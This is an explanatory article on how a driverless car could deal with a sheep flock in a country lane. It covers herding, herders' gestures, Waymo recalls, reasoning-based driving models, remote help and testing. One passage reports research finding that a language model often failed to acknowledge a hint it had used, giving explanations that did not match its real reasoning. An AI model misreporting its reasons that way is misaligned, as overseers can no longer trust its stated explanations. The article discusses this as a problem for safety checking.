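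A car that creeps towards the back of a flock is therefore herding it. In open country the sheep can spread out to the sides, but in the lane they can only move up against the sheep in front, which the herder may be holding back. Packed tightly, at 0.6 square metres each, the sixty sheep would cover about 10 m of the lane instead of 17 m. A car moving at 1.2 m/s covers those 7 m in about 6 seconds. After that, the nearest animals have to squeeze past the bumper, climb over each other or go into the ditch. A panicking flock can smother or trample its weaker members, and pregnant ewes can lose their lambs after a chase.

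The direction of travel also matters, because creeping past an oncoming flock should work better than pushing through one from behind. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist whose diagrams many handling courses use, describes a point of balance at about the animal's shoulder. A person behind the shoulder sends the animal forwards, while a person in front of it makes the animal stop or back away. A car that meets a flock head-on passes each sheep from head to tail, so it soon ends up behind the shoulder and encourages the sheep to keep going. A car that overtakes a flock ends up in front of the shoulder, where it may halt the sheep or turn it across the bonnet. Handlers learned this on foot, though, and a car that almost fills the lane may frighten sheep in ways a person doesn't.

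Creeping forward is likely to help only if the animals are used to traffic, have somewhere to go, and are already moving calmly past the car. The car also has to go slower than most people would guess. At 1.2 m/s on mud, with a half-second reaction time, it takes nearly a metre to stop, so it would hit a lamb that stepped out half a metre ahead.

An electric vehicle is almost silent at walking pace. The quiet helps when the vehicle is standing among sheep, but sheep approached from behind may not notice it until it is well inside their flight distance, because they can't see directly behind themselves. A sheep that discovers a car 2 m away is more likely to bolt than one that has heard it coming for half a minute. Many countries require electric cars to make an artificial noise at low speed to protect pedestrians, which may also alert sheep. But if the noise begins abruptly as the car pulls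 away, it could startle the animals next to it. Fading it in before the car moves seems better, and a developer could test that cheaply with one car and a farmer's help.

### Reading the herder's arms

The herder can settle most of these questions with a gesture, provided the software can interpret it. Usually, one network finds the person, a second estimates the positions of joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists in each frame, and a third classifies how the joints move over a second or two. The software can recognise a raised palm from a single frame, but beckoning is a repeated movement, so it needs a sequence of frames to distinguish it from an arm that happens to be raised.

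Distance limits how well the vehicle can judge the direction of a herder's arm. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 25 cm forearm covers 25 pixels at 10 m but only about 6 at 40 m, where a 2-pixel error in locating a joint can greatly change the arm's apparent direction. Sheep hide the herder's legs but usually not the arms. A herder in a dark coat at the back of the flock, against a hedge, is much harder to make out than a traffic officer.

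A bigger problem is that most of a herder's gestures are not meant for the car. The same sweep of the arm can mean "go on" to a driver, a dog or a ewe that has stopped to eat. To judge who a gesture is for, the car can use whether the herder is facing it and looking at it, and who responds. If the dog runs off after a wave, the herder was probably signalling to the dog.

A stopped car may also have to decide whose directions to follow. A police officer, unlike a passer-by, can overrule a traffic light. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not an officer waves it through a red light, or if the police send it down a road where it isn't allowed to drive. Similar questions arise in the countryside, where a helpful walker may beckon the car forward without having noticed the lamb behind the front wheel, or a farmer may wave it into an unmapped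 field.

Uniforms help with officers, but a herder may wear anything. Better clues are that the person walks with the flock, carries a stick, works a dog, and gets the sheep to move. The car need not identify the herder with equal certainty for every signal, however. Suppose that moving wrongly is *k* times as bad as waiting needlessly. If the probability that a person with authority really means "come on" is *p*, moving is worthwhile only when

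*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If *k* is 100, the car needs to be 99 per cent sure before it obeys someone waving it forward. For a raised palm, as for a possible obstacle, a 1 per cent chance is enough to justify stopping. The car should therefore stop for almost anyone who signals it to, but move forward for very few people. Pranksters will exploit this, and some already stand in front of robotaxis for fun. That nuisance is worth tolerating to avoid driving through a flock because a stranger waved the car on.

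Even a genuine "come on" from the herder means only that the herder is content for the car to move. The herder may not know that the car is 1.9 m wide or that its software can no longer detect the left edge of the tarmac, so the car still has to check the ground itself.

### The officer behind the traffic

An automated driver should also keep obeying a signal to stop after it loses sight of the person who gave it. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo taxi approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* ("Waymo, double recall for 4,488 robotaxis"), an officer signalled it to stop and it halted at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction seemed clear, the taxi drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

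Waymo's second recall of 19 November, numbered 26E087, concerns this fault and covers the whole fleet. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* ("Driverless taxis have two more major safety faults") adds that the crash was the only one Waymo linked to the fault, and that the software did not adequately retain an officer's command while the officer was temporarily hidden. Waymo began sending out a corrected version in mid-September and finished on 6 November, before it filed the recall. TecnoAndroid attributes part of the delay to Waymo's discussions with the regulator about how to handle manual signals.

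*Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that an outside review had already concluded that the cars could respond correctly to traffic officers' hand signals. The crash doesn't contradict that, since the taxi read the signal and stopped, but it suggests that a test of recognition can miss what happens ten seconds later.

At the junction, the car lost the command and also seems to have treated the space behind the obstruction as free when it was unknown. Either keeping the command or treating that space as unknown might have prevented the crash. In the lane, the herder may raise a hand and then disappear behind a hedge or a tractor, or bend down to lift a lamb. If the flock takes 45 seconds to pass, a car that stores the signal for only a few seconds will start looking for gaps while most of the sheep are still in front of it.

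The remedy resembles the two-layer grid, which remembers the road surface but lets its record of empty space expire. The car should likewise remember a stop signal until something cancels it, such as a clear "come on" from the same person. Losing sight of that person should never cancel it. However, a herder may raise a hand, follow the last sheep past the car and leave without signalling again. A car that required an explicit release would keep waiting after the road had cleared. It would be reasonable to let the signal lapse if the car has tracked both the herder and the flock out of the lane ahead.

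Waymo had a similar fault before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes taxis that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's update may not have fixed this. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into numerous further incidents with school buses, most of which happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. A herder's nod is harder to recognize than a stop arm folding back, so an automated driver will need a lot of care in treating one as a signal to go.

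### A moving roadblock

Some instructions involve no gesture. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on to hold traffic back while someone clears the road ahead. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 so that debris could be removed, and a driverless Waymo tried to get past. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the taxi edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitates before an officer closes the gap. The taxi then stayed behind with the other traffic, according to the Highway Patrol's account in Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

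This incident falls under the closed-lane recall, but it belongs with the hand-signal incidents. Nobody formally told the taxi to stay back, but even drivers who have never seen a traffic break understand that they shouldn't overtake a police car that swerves in front of them with its lights on. Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but says he slowed down and stayed behind. He argues that driving is as much social behaviour as rule-following, and expects robotaxis to learn it "recall by recall".

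A herder and sixty sheep form a roadblock moving at about 4 km/h. A planner shouldn't treat a gap in the flock as free space to drive into, just as it shouldn't with a gap between cones. It needs a rule that a group under someone's control counts as a single barrier, including the spaces inside it, until that person lets traffic through.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes Waymo describing its freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The American regulator takes a harder line on unusual scenes. *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) reports that its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers in July that failing to detect and respond to emergency scenes is a "functional insufficiency", and that such scenes are not rare edge cases. He was not writing about farm animals, but a flock on the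 road is not an edge case in sheep country either, and a company that offers rides there could hardly call it unforeseeable.

### Models that put their reasons into words

Covering every such scene with its own rule would take a very long list. Some developers hope to avoid this with driving models built on the same technology as chatbots, which have learned from text and pictures what a herder is and why people don't drive through flocks. Waymo presented one, EMMA, as a research model in 2024. EMMA builds on Google's Gemini, takes in camera images and a route instruction, and writes out the car's future positions as text. Before it writes the path, it can also describe the scene, list the objects that matter, predict what they will do and choose a general action, such as slowing down. Waymo found that this reasoning improved the planned paths by about 6 per cent. EMMA could handle only a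 few frames at a time and did not use lidar or radar, which would make it poor at telling whether someone was waving.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, was trained on driving clips labelled with the causes of each decision. In a lane full of sheep, it might produce something like "stay stopped, because sheep fill the lane and the herder has a palm raised", followed by a planned path that keeps the car where it is. Nvidia reported that the model's planned paths were up to 12 per cent more accurate in difficult scenes than those of a version that produced no reasoning, and that it took 99 milliseconds per decision in a test car. These are the developer's own figures, mostly for traffic on ordinary roads, and an average gain of a few per cent doesn't establish that the model can interpret a herder's signals.

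The model's stated reason is useful only if it matches what the car does. Writing "wait for the herder" is misleading if the car then accelerates. Nvidia addressed this by converting the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or turning left, and rewarding the model when these matched what it had written. The reward raised the consistency score by 37 per cent.

However, a model's explanation can match what the car does without giving the real reason for it. Suppose the model writes that it is waiting for the herder, but it would have waited anyway because it can't find any tarmac. When the sheep move on and the tarmac reappears, the car will set off even if the herder's hand is raised. Tests on ordinary language models give reason to suspect such explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to their questions, and the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the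 hint in only about a quarter of the cases in which it had used it. Those were text questions, so the rate may be quite different for driving. A developer could check by editing the herder out of the video and running the model again. If the model still writes that it is waiting for the herder, or the car waits exactly as long, the stated reason was not the real one.

A stationary car is still a good place to use a language model. The car has seconds rather than milliseconds to decide, and language models are better than geometric methods at judging who is in charge, whether a wave is meant for the dog, and whether the sheep are leaving or settling down. The safest arrangement would let the model's answer keep the car waiting or prompt a call for help, but would require separate confirmation from the sensors and the stored signal before the car moved.

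### A procedure for the lane

The following procedure combines the evidence and calculations into one sequence of actions. No company or regulator has published it. The times and distances are starting values that a developer would have to adjust after testing with real flocks. The procedure begins with the car stationary in the lane, about 5 m from the nearest sheep.

1. Hold the brakes, keep the wheels straight, dip the headlights and switch on the hazard lights. Do not use the horn.
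2. Find the herder, and keep looking throughout. If anyone signals the car to stop, store the signal. It stays in force until the same person or a police officer clearly beckons, or until the car has tracked both that person and the flock out of the lane ahead. If the herder beckons while sheep are close, go to line 7. If the herder or an officer asks the car to go back, go to line 8.
3. Watch the flock for 5 seconds. If the sheep are coming towards the car or filing past it, go to line 4. If they are walking away, go to line 5. If they are standing or milling about, go to line 6.
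4. Stay still until the last sheep has passed, then go to line 10. If none passes for 30 seconds, go to line 6.
5. Stay still until the gap is 20 m and make the checks in line 10. Then follow no faster than the flock walks. Stop and return to line 3 if the gap falls below 15 m or any sheep starts to run. When the flock has left the lane, go to line 10.
6. Wait for another 60 seconds. If the sheep start to move off, return to line 3. If they are being crushed against the front of the car, go to line 8. If nothing has changed at the end, go to line 9.
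7. Creep forward only if the map and the visible tarmac agree on where the lane's edges are, and the sheep are passing calmly with room to stay out of the ditch. If not, stay still and return to line 3. Keep below 1.2 m/s. Stop if a sheep comes within 1 m of the front bumper, turns back or steps off the tarmac, and return to line 3.
8. Reverse only along the car's own wheel tracks, at 1.5 m/s or less, with no person, animal or vehicle behind. Go no further than the sheep need, and do not go round the bend unless someone is watching the road there. If the car reaches a gateway with surveyed, firm ground, it may turn round if the detour is shorter than the likely wait. Otherwise, return to line 3. If it can't reverse safely, go to line 9.
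9. Call for help and stay still. If the sheep clear the lane before help comes, go to line 10.
10. Before moving off, confirm that no stop signal is in force, that short-range sensors detect nothing beside or under the car, and that the tarmac ahead is visible and matches the map. If any check fails, go to line 9.
11. Drive at walking pace for the first 30 m, in case a lamb is trailing behind the flock. Then keep below 22 km/h, the limit for mud with 25 m in view and a possible oncoming car, until the tarmac is clean or the view opens up.

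## When should it ask a human for help?

When a car stopped in front of the flock has no other options, it stays still and asks for help. Help may come from a person in the driver's seat or from an employee of the operator hundreds of kilometres away. They have different strengths, but neither can help until the car has stopped.

### A person in the driver's seat

A Level 3 system issues a takeover request when it needs help. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments on how quickly people respond. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were slower with a phone or tablet in their hands and faster when the situation was urgent. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no emergency. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing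 else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, and the slowest response took nearly 26 seconds.

These times measure when people act on the controls, which may be before they understand the scene. Someone who looks up from a book could grab the wheel within three seconds and steer onto the grass over the ditch because it is the only open ground in sight.

UN Regulation 157 allows about ten seconds for a person to respond, which would be far too long for a car still moving in its lane. The warning must intensify within the first four seconds, but the system keeps driving in the meantime. At 60 km/h, the car would travel 167 m in ten seconds. With 25 m of clear view, it would reach the first sheep in 1.5 seconds. Even at 35 km/h it would take only 2.6 seconds, so an average person would take over at about the moment of impact.

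The vehicle therefore has to stop before asking a human for help. It could sound a warning as soon as it detects the flock, since the person may notice a car coming up behind, but it should keep control until it has stopped. Handing over control while moving would need about 210 m of notice, which is the distance covered in the ten seconds plus the 43 m needed to stop. In the lane, only a signal from beyond the bend could give that much notice.

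Once the car has stopped, the person in the seat is best placed to help, because they can lower the window and talk to the herder, or get out and feel for the ditch with a foot. The request should include the specific problem, such as "left edge of road not detected", because "take over" alone leaves the person to find the ditch themselves.

### Advice and remote driving

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so people help it over a mobile network. In remote assistance, a human gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps control. In remote driving, the human steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

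In February 2026, United States senator Edward Markey asked seven developers how they use such help. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied that its staff advise a lorry much as a dispatcher advises a human driver, but cannot drive it. The table combines the companies' letters with delays that the senator's staff collected for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time data takes to travel one way between vehicle and helper.

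| Company | Where the helpers work | One-way delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 16 km/h |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | No |
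| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Tesla calls remote driving a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 3 km/h or less. Waymo has a more limited tool, which can prompt a stopped car to move forward at about 3 km/h with the steering at a fixed angle. The tool is meant to move the car off a fast road and onto the shoulder. When Waymo replied in February, it had never used the tool outside training.

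Delay matters most for remote driving. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Suppose a helper drives the car along the lane with delays like Motional's and needs one second to react. At 16 km/h, the car travels about 6 m after something goes wrong before the helper corrects it. If the car is heading 8 degrees away from the lane's direction, it drifts 0.86 m sideways in that distance, more than the 0.8 m between the car and the ditch. At 3 km/h, it drifts only 0.17 m in the same time.

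Remote driving is still risky at low speed. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce, de fapt, mașinile* (2026) ("Five Tesla Robotaxi accidents raise questions about who is really driving the cars") reports the news site Electrek's analysis of American crash reports. In five of 36 reported incidents, a human was driving the Tesla remotely. One car touched a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.6 km/h while squeezing past a concrete mixer, and another hit a rubbish container in a narrow alley in Austin at 1.6 km/h. In earlier cases, cars hit a metal fence at 13 km/h and a construction barrier at 14.5 km/h. None of the five crashes injured anyone. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive remotely, so the crash rate is unknown. These crashes happened in tight spaces with solid objects in plain view, and a hidden ditch would be harder to avoid.

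### What passes between the car and the helper

*Augmented trajectories for autonomous vehicles* (Herbach and Fairfield, 2017), a patent by Google engineers, describes how a car and a human helper could exchange information. The car first sends a small amount of data, with each nearby object reduced to a simple solid shape. The helper can then ask for more, such as photographs, video or sound, and the car checks that the network has enough capacity before sending it.

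Next, the car proposes a path that leaves its original route and rejoins it further on. The helper approves the path or changes it, and the car checks any changed path against its sensors and driving rules before it moves. Under the patent, the helper can also relax a rule, in which case the car checks the path against the relaxed rule. The patent also allows a path that ignores an object in the way, which would be sensible for a floating plastic bag but dangerous for a lamb.

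Companies now describe similar arrangements in their letters, although it's unclear from the letters whether any of them follows this patent. Waymo's letter describes requests that range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. Its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a human answers. The average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds". Zoox's helpers, called tacticians, can see and hear what the ADS detects and what it plans to do, and may suggest a path.

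All seven companies claim that their vehicles will refuse dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to cross its path. The same check matters with livestock. A sheep walking at 1.2 m/s covers 12 m during a ten-second exchange, so a gap that the helper saw at the start may have closed by the time the answer arrives. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay in reaching a helper in the Philippines, which worries the senator's staff, matters little here because the sheep moves only 12 cm in that time.

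### A helper who sees the same sheep

Poor rural coverage can limit what a vehicle can send to a human helper. On a connection of 100 kilobits per second, descriptions of sixty sheep at 100 bytes each take about half a second to send, while a 200-kilobyte photograph takes 16 seconds. Live video at 2 megabits per second needs twenty times the available capacity, so a helper who needs it to interpret someone's arm signal will not get it.

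A better connection would not let the remote helper see the hidden road. The simple shapes represent objects, not ditches, so the helper would see sixty blocks with what looks like open ground on either side. A photograph would add what looks like level grass. In Google's older example with cattle, the remote expert widened the car's path to keep it away from the last cow, but the same correction in the lane would put two wheels over the ditch.

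The car's final check might not prevent this either. If a rule requires the car to stay on the tarmac, the car would reject the wider path, but under Google's patent the helper could relax that rule. For this lane, the designers should make the surveyed edge of the tarmac a limit that no remote helper can remove. They could also draw that edge over the helper's live picture and show the helper a photograph of the same place when the lane was clear.

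A remote human is much more useful for questions about people and animals. Most people can tell at a glance which person is the herder, whether a wave was meant for the dog, or whether the flock has settled down to graze. The car could send a short clip with one specific question, such as "Is this person signalling to me?", and use its map and sensors to locate the road.

The car should also ask for help only when the answer could change what it does next. While the sheep are moving steadily past, it should wait whatever the helper thinks, so a call would waste time. It should ask when the flock has stopped moving, when a gesture is ambiguous, or when the lane has cleared and the car still can't match the tarmac to its map.

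### The wrong answer in Austin

A human helper can answer even a specific question wrongly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The taxi asked a helper, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. This account comes from a preliminary report by the American accident investigator, the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

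Senator Markey's staff reasonably use the case to question the claim that vehicles ignore dangerous advice. They also ask whether the helper lacked an American driving licence or received old information over a slow connection. The helper was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing cannot be the explanation. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation, because the bus was standing still with its arms out.

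The more basic problem is that a car can't verify a helper's answer just by checking its path for obstacles. The taxi could confirm that nothing blocked its way past the bus, but it had asked about the signals because its software was uncertain about them, so it had less basis for questioning the helper's answer. A similar mistake could happen in the lane if a helper overlooked the herder's raised hand.

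One remedy is to treat the answer as evidence and combine it with the car's own. Suppose the software is 90 per cent sure that someone has signalled it to stop, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that helpers are right 98 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. A "no" then multiplies the odds by 2/98:

9 × 2/98 ≈ 0.18

The probability that the signal is real is still about 16 per cent, far above the roughly 1 per cent that justifies staying put. A second "no" from another helper would bring it down to 0.4 per cent, provided the two people don't make the same mistake for the same reason. Asking twice would have delayed the taxi in Austin by a few seconds.

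Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that the public should judge the safety of the car and the remote helper together. The companies reply that their software performs the whole driving task and can reject any suggestion. That distinction holds for steering and braking, which a human would do poorly with a 250-millisecond delay. But the taxi in Austin was standing still and set off after a human told it that there were no signals. A safety assessment that leaves out that person's mistakes would be incomplete, whatever the law calls them.

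### Three incidents in which vehicles needed help

Help can also come too late because the vehicle hasn't detected the problem. When the Zoox robotaxi drove into smoke at the Las Vegas fire in June 2026, remote guidance helped it reverse out, but only after it had entered the scene and stopped. According to Zoox's letter, its tacticians are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request, and smoke that the software hasn't detected won't trigger one. Mistaking the grass beside the lane for a place to pull over wouldn't trigger one either. The remote help with reversing is more encouraging, because a car in front of a frightened flock may need the same help.

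The layout of a blockage in Austin in June 2023 was closer to that of the lane. Illegally parked cars had narrowed a street, where two robotaxis from Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, got into difficulty and significantly delayed traffic. *Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Delay Incident and Rapid Response* (2025), a conference paper from a US government energy laboratory, examines the advice Cruise's control centre gave them. It judges the outcome good and reasonable, given how hard the blockage was to get around.

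Waiting usually works for a flock, but it could not solve Cruise's problem because parked cars stay where they are. The paper also notes that Cruise's routes avoided the main roads. A planner that routes cars along quiet streets will send them to places where one obstacle can block the whole road. On a day when farmers are moving sheep, a car that takes a longer route on a two-lane road may not need to call for help.

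If advice fails, the operator has to send somebody. That went badly in Chandler, Arizona, where cones blocked the lane of a driverless Waymo minivan. *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic* (Hawkins, 2021) reports that the van began to drive away when the roadside crew arrived, then pulled over and blocked a three-lane road. On a road blocked by sheep, the crew would be on foot among the animals. The car may reasonably leave while the crew is still many kilometres away, if the flock has gone and the operator knows. Once the crew is close, the car should stay where it is until a crew member releases it.

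### How many helpers a fleet needs

The number of helpers who are busy at any moment, on average, is

vehicles × minutes of help per call / minutes between calls

If 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help every eight hours, they will keep about two helpers busy on average (1,000 × 1 / 480). If each vehicle asks every ten minutes instead, they will keep 100 busy.

An operator needs more helpers than the average number of calls would suggest, because calls bunch together. If the calls in the first case arrive at random and their lengths vary around one minute, nearly half the callers would have to wait with three helpers, 20 per cent with four, and 7 per cent with five. This standard call-centre calculation assumes that vehicles call independently of one another.

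That assumption fails when many vehicles meet the same problem at once. Suppose the operator has five helpers on duty, and every car starts needing a minute of help after every ten minutes of driving. The helpers can answer five calls a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars would get help only once every 200 minutes and would stand still for more than three hours of that time.

Of the seven companies, only Waymo said in its letter how many helpers it has on duty. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports about 70 on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 vehicles. About half are in Arizona and Michigan, and half are in the Philippines. A specially trained team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and deals with the police.

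All seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's staffing figures do set an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so if all 70 helpers were busy around the clock, they could give it one minute of help for every 9 km. The true rate must be lower because people need time between calls, but it could be one minute per 20 km or one minute per 2,000 km.

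Motional says that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share has since fallen to about 6 per cent, which the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. This suggests that software can take over a common type of call, though a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that the total number fell. Better lane changing would not help with a flock on a single-track road, where there is no other lane.

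At Waymo, a helper answers one request, usually within seconds, and then returns to a general pool. This keeps helpers available, but a car that calls twice about the same flock may get two different people, and the second may not know that the herder raised a hand to stop the car a minute earlier. The car should therefore send its stored stop signal and a short history with every call.

### The San Francisco power cut

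On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally asked a human helper to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

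Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during minor outages. After this outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about outages so they could cross with fewer checks.

A city hearing in March 2026 produced less flattering details. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's own data showed 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* says the count covers stoppages of at least two minutes. The count works out to roughly one stoppage for every four dark signals the fleet crossed, although some stoppages may have had other causes.

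City staff trying to clear the streets also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

In a statement carried by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson also blamed some of the delays on the outage's effect on local connectivity. Connectivity is the part of the case that applies most directly to a country lane, where a weak connection may be normal. The rest of the comparison is looser, because dark signals affected hundreds of cars within hours, while one flock affects one or two. A rural fleet would see a similar surge only if many farmers moved their animals at the same time, or if snow hid every lane in the district.

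Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's explanation, but the rule that made the cars request confirmation was also part of the system's design. The cars could already cross a dark junction by themselves, so the confirmation was an extra precaution. It became a hazard when it left a car stopped in the junction. A rule for flocks needs testing at the fleet's eventual size, with every car requesting help at once.

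Robotaxis also blocked one another that night. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately. The same problem could arise if two of an operator's cars stop one behind the other at a flock. If the front car has to reverse, somebody must first move the car behind it.

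Operators have some ways to control the load. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are, and can bring in more staff or put fewer robotaxis into service. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a system for ranking problems by urgency. In such a system, a car stopped just beyond a blind bend should rank well above one waiting at a farm gate.

A mid-2026 version of California's bill SB 1246 would require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to CalMatters. This would help with the network but not necessarily with staffing, so there could still be too few people to answer the calls. The bill would also guarantee emergency crews a contact at the scene who can help, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances* from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. A herder on the road would probably find that person more useful than a hotline.

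### If nobody answers

The companies agree that a vehicle must remain safe even if no human answers. Aurora's lorries, for example, would pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars would look for an appropriate place to pull over. The lane has no such place, so a car that loses its connection there has to stay on the tarmac just beyond the bend. If two cars an hour travel in that direction, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will arrive from behind during a 53-minute wait. With ten cars an hour, it is almost certain.

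A car that has asked a human whether the herder is signalling it to stop must never treat silence as permission to go. It should remain stopped however long the question goes unanswered, and keep tracking the sheep and the herder while it waits, because the flock may leave the road. If the flock leaves, the car can cancel the call, make its usual checks before moving off, and drive on without anyone's approval. Requiring remote approval at that point could leave the car blocking an empty lane for an hour.

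It also needs to be able to reverse by itself, because there may be no time to wait for a connection if the herder asks it to go back or the sheep are being crushed against the bumper. Its recorded wheel tracks are enough to guide it back as far as the blind bend.

Sometimes the car cannot move safely at all, for example when mud covers its sensors or someone beside a wheel has disappeared from view. It then has to hold its brakes, keep its hazard lights on and use messages stored on board to tell any passengers what is happening. It should keep enough battery power to do this until a crew arrives, which could take hours on a remote farm.

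Operators can map mobile coverage in advance. If a car depends on remote approval to restart or reverse, its operational design domain should exclude roads where the signal regularly disappears. A developer can test for this dependence by disconnecting the modem and sending the car around a bend to meet a real flock, with a safety driver on board.

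## How can anyone show that it handles such scenes safely?

Developers can test a car by sending it round a bend towards a real flock. If it stops and waits, they know it can handle the scene, but they need thousands of encounters to show that it will do so nearly every time. Herds are too rare on most roads to provide that many.

### Three thousand flocks

Suppose a car fails in a fraction *p* of its encounters with herds, where failing means hitting an animal or a person, or putting a wheel in the ditch. If the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean encounters, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about

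*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean encounters are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a car meets a herd. If it happens once every 50,000 km, test cars would have to drive 150 million km to meet 3,000 herds. A hundred cars that each covered 200 km of farm lanes a day would need more than 20 years to do that. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week and would cover the distance in about five months, but it operates in places with almost no sheep.

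A good car can also fail this test. A car that fails only once in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than the target, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000. One failure raises the number of encounters needed to about 4,700. Developers also change their software often, and after each change someone has to justify counting the earlier encounters. The test also assumes that encounters are independent, but ten meetings with the same farmer, dog and flock on the same lane hardly are.

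### What city crash rates leave out

Waymo has published far stronger statistics about ordinary traffic. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, but the method is public and the difference is large.

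Such a figure is almost no guide to how a car handles herds. If a car fails in one herd encounter out of ten, and meets a herd once every 50 million km in a city, those failures add 0.002 crashes per million km, which no crash study could detect. On lanes with a herd every 50,000 km, the same software would add two crashes per million km, enough to reveal the problem.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can supply evidence sooner. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the European Commission presented research to UN regulators in October 2026 in which several warning measures were tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where guessing would score 0.5. This means it ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

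The distance to the nearest obstacle would be a poor measure of safety around a flock, because a car stopped 5 m from sixty sheep is in no danger. Measuring how hard the car has to brake for animals would be more useful.

### Dummies and live sheep on a test track

A team can stage these encounters on a closed track much faster than they occur on public roads. At 20 minutes a run, 3,000 runs take 1,000 hours, or about six months of working days. The rule of three then applies only to encounters like the staged ones. If every run uses the same bend, light and row of dummies, a perfect record puts an upper limit on the failure rate for that scene but leaves dusk, mud and lambs untested.

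The best-known animal dummy is a moose that Magnus Gens, a Swedish engineering student, built out of rubber plates in 2001 so that carmakers could measure what a collision does to a windscreen. A dummy for testing an automated driver has to move, look right to cameras, reflect laser pulses as wool does and give a realistic radar echo. Sixty dummies on a few sliding platforms could cross the lane convincingly, but they would not bunch up, turn back or split around the car as real sheep can.

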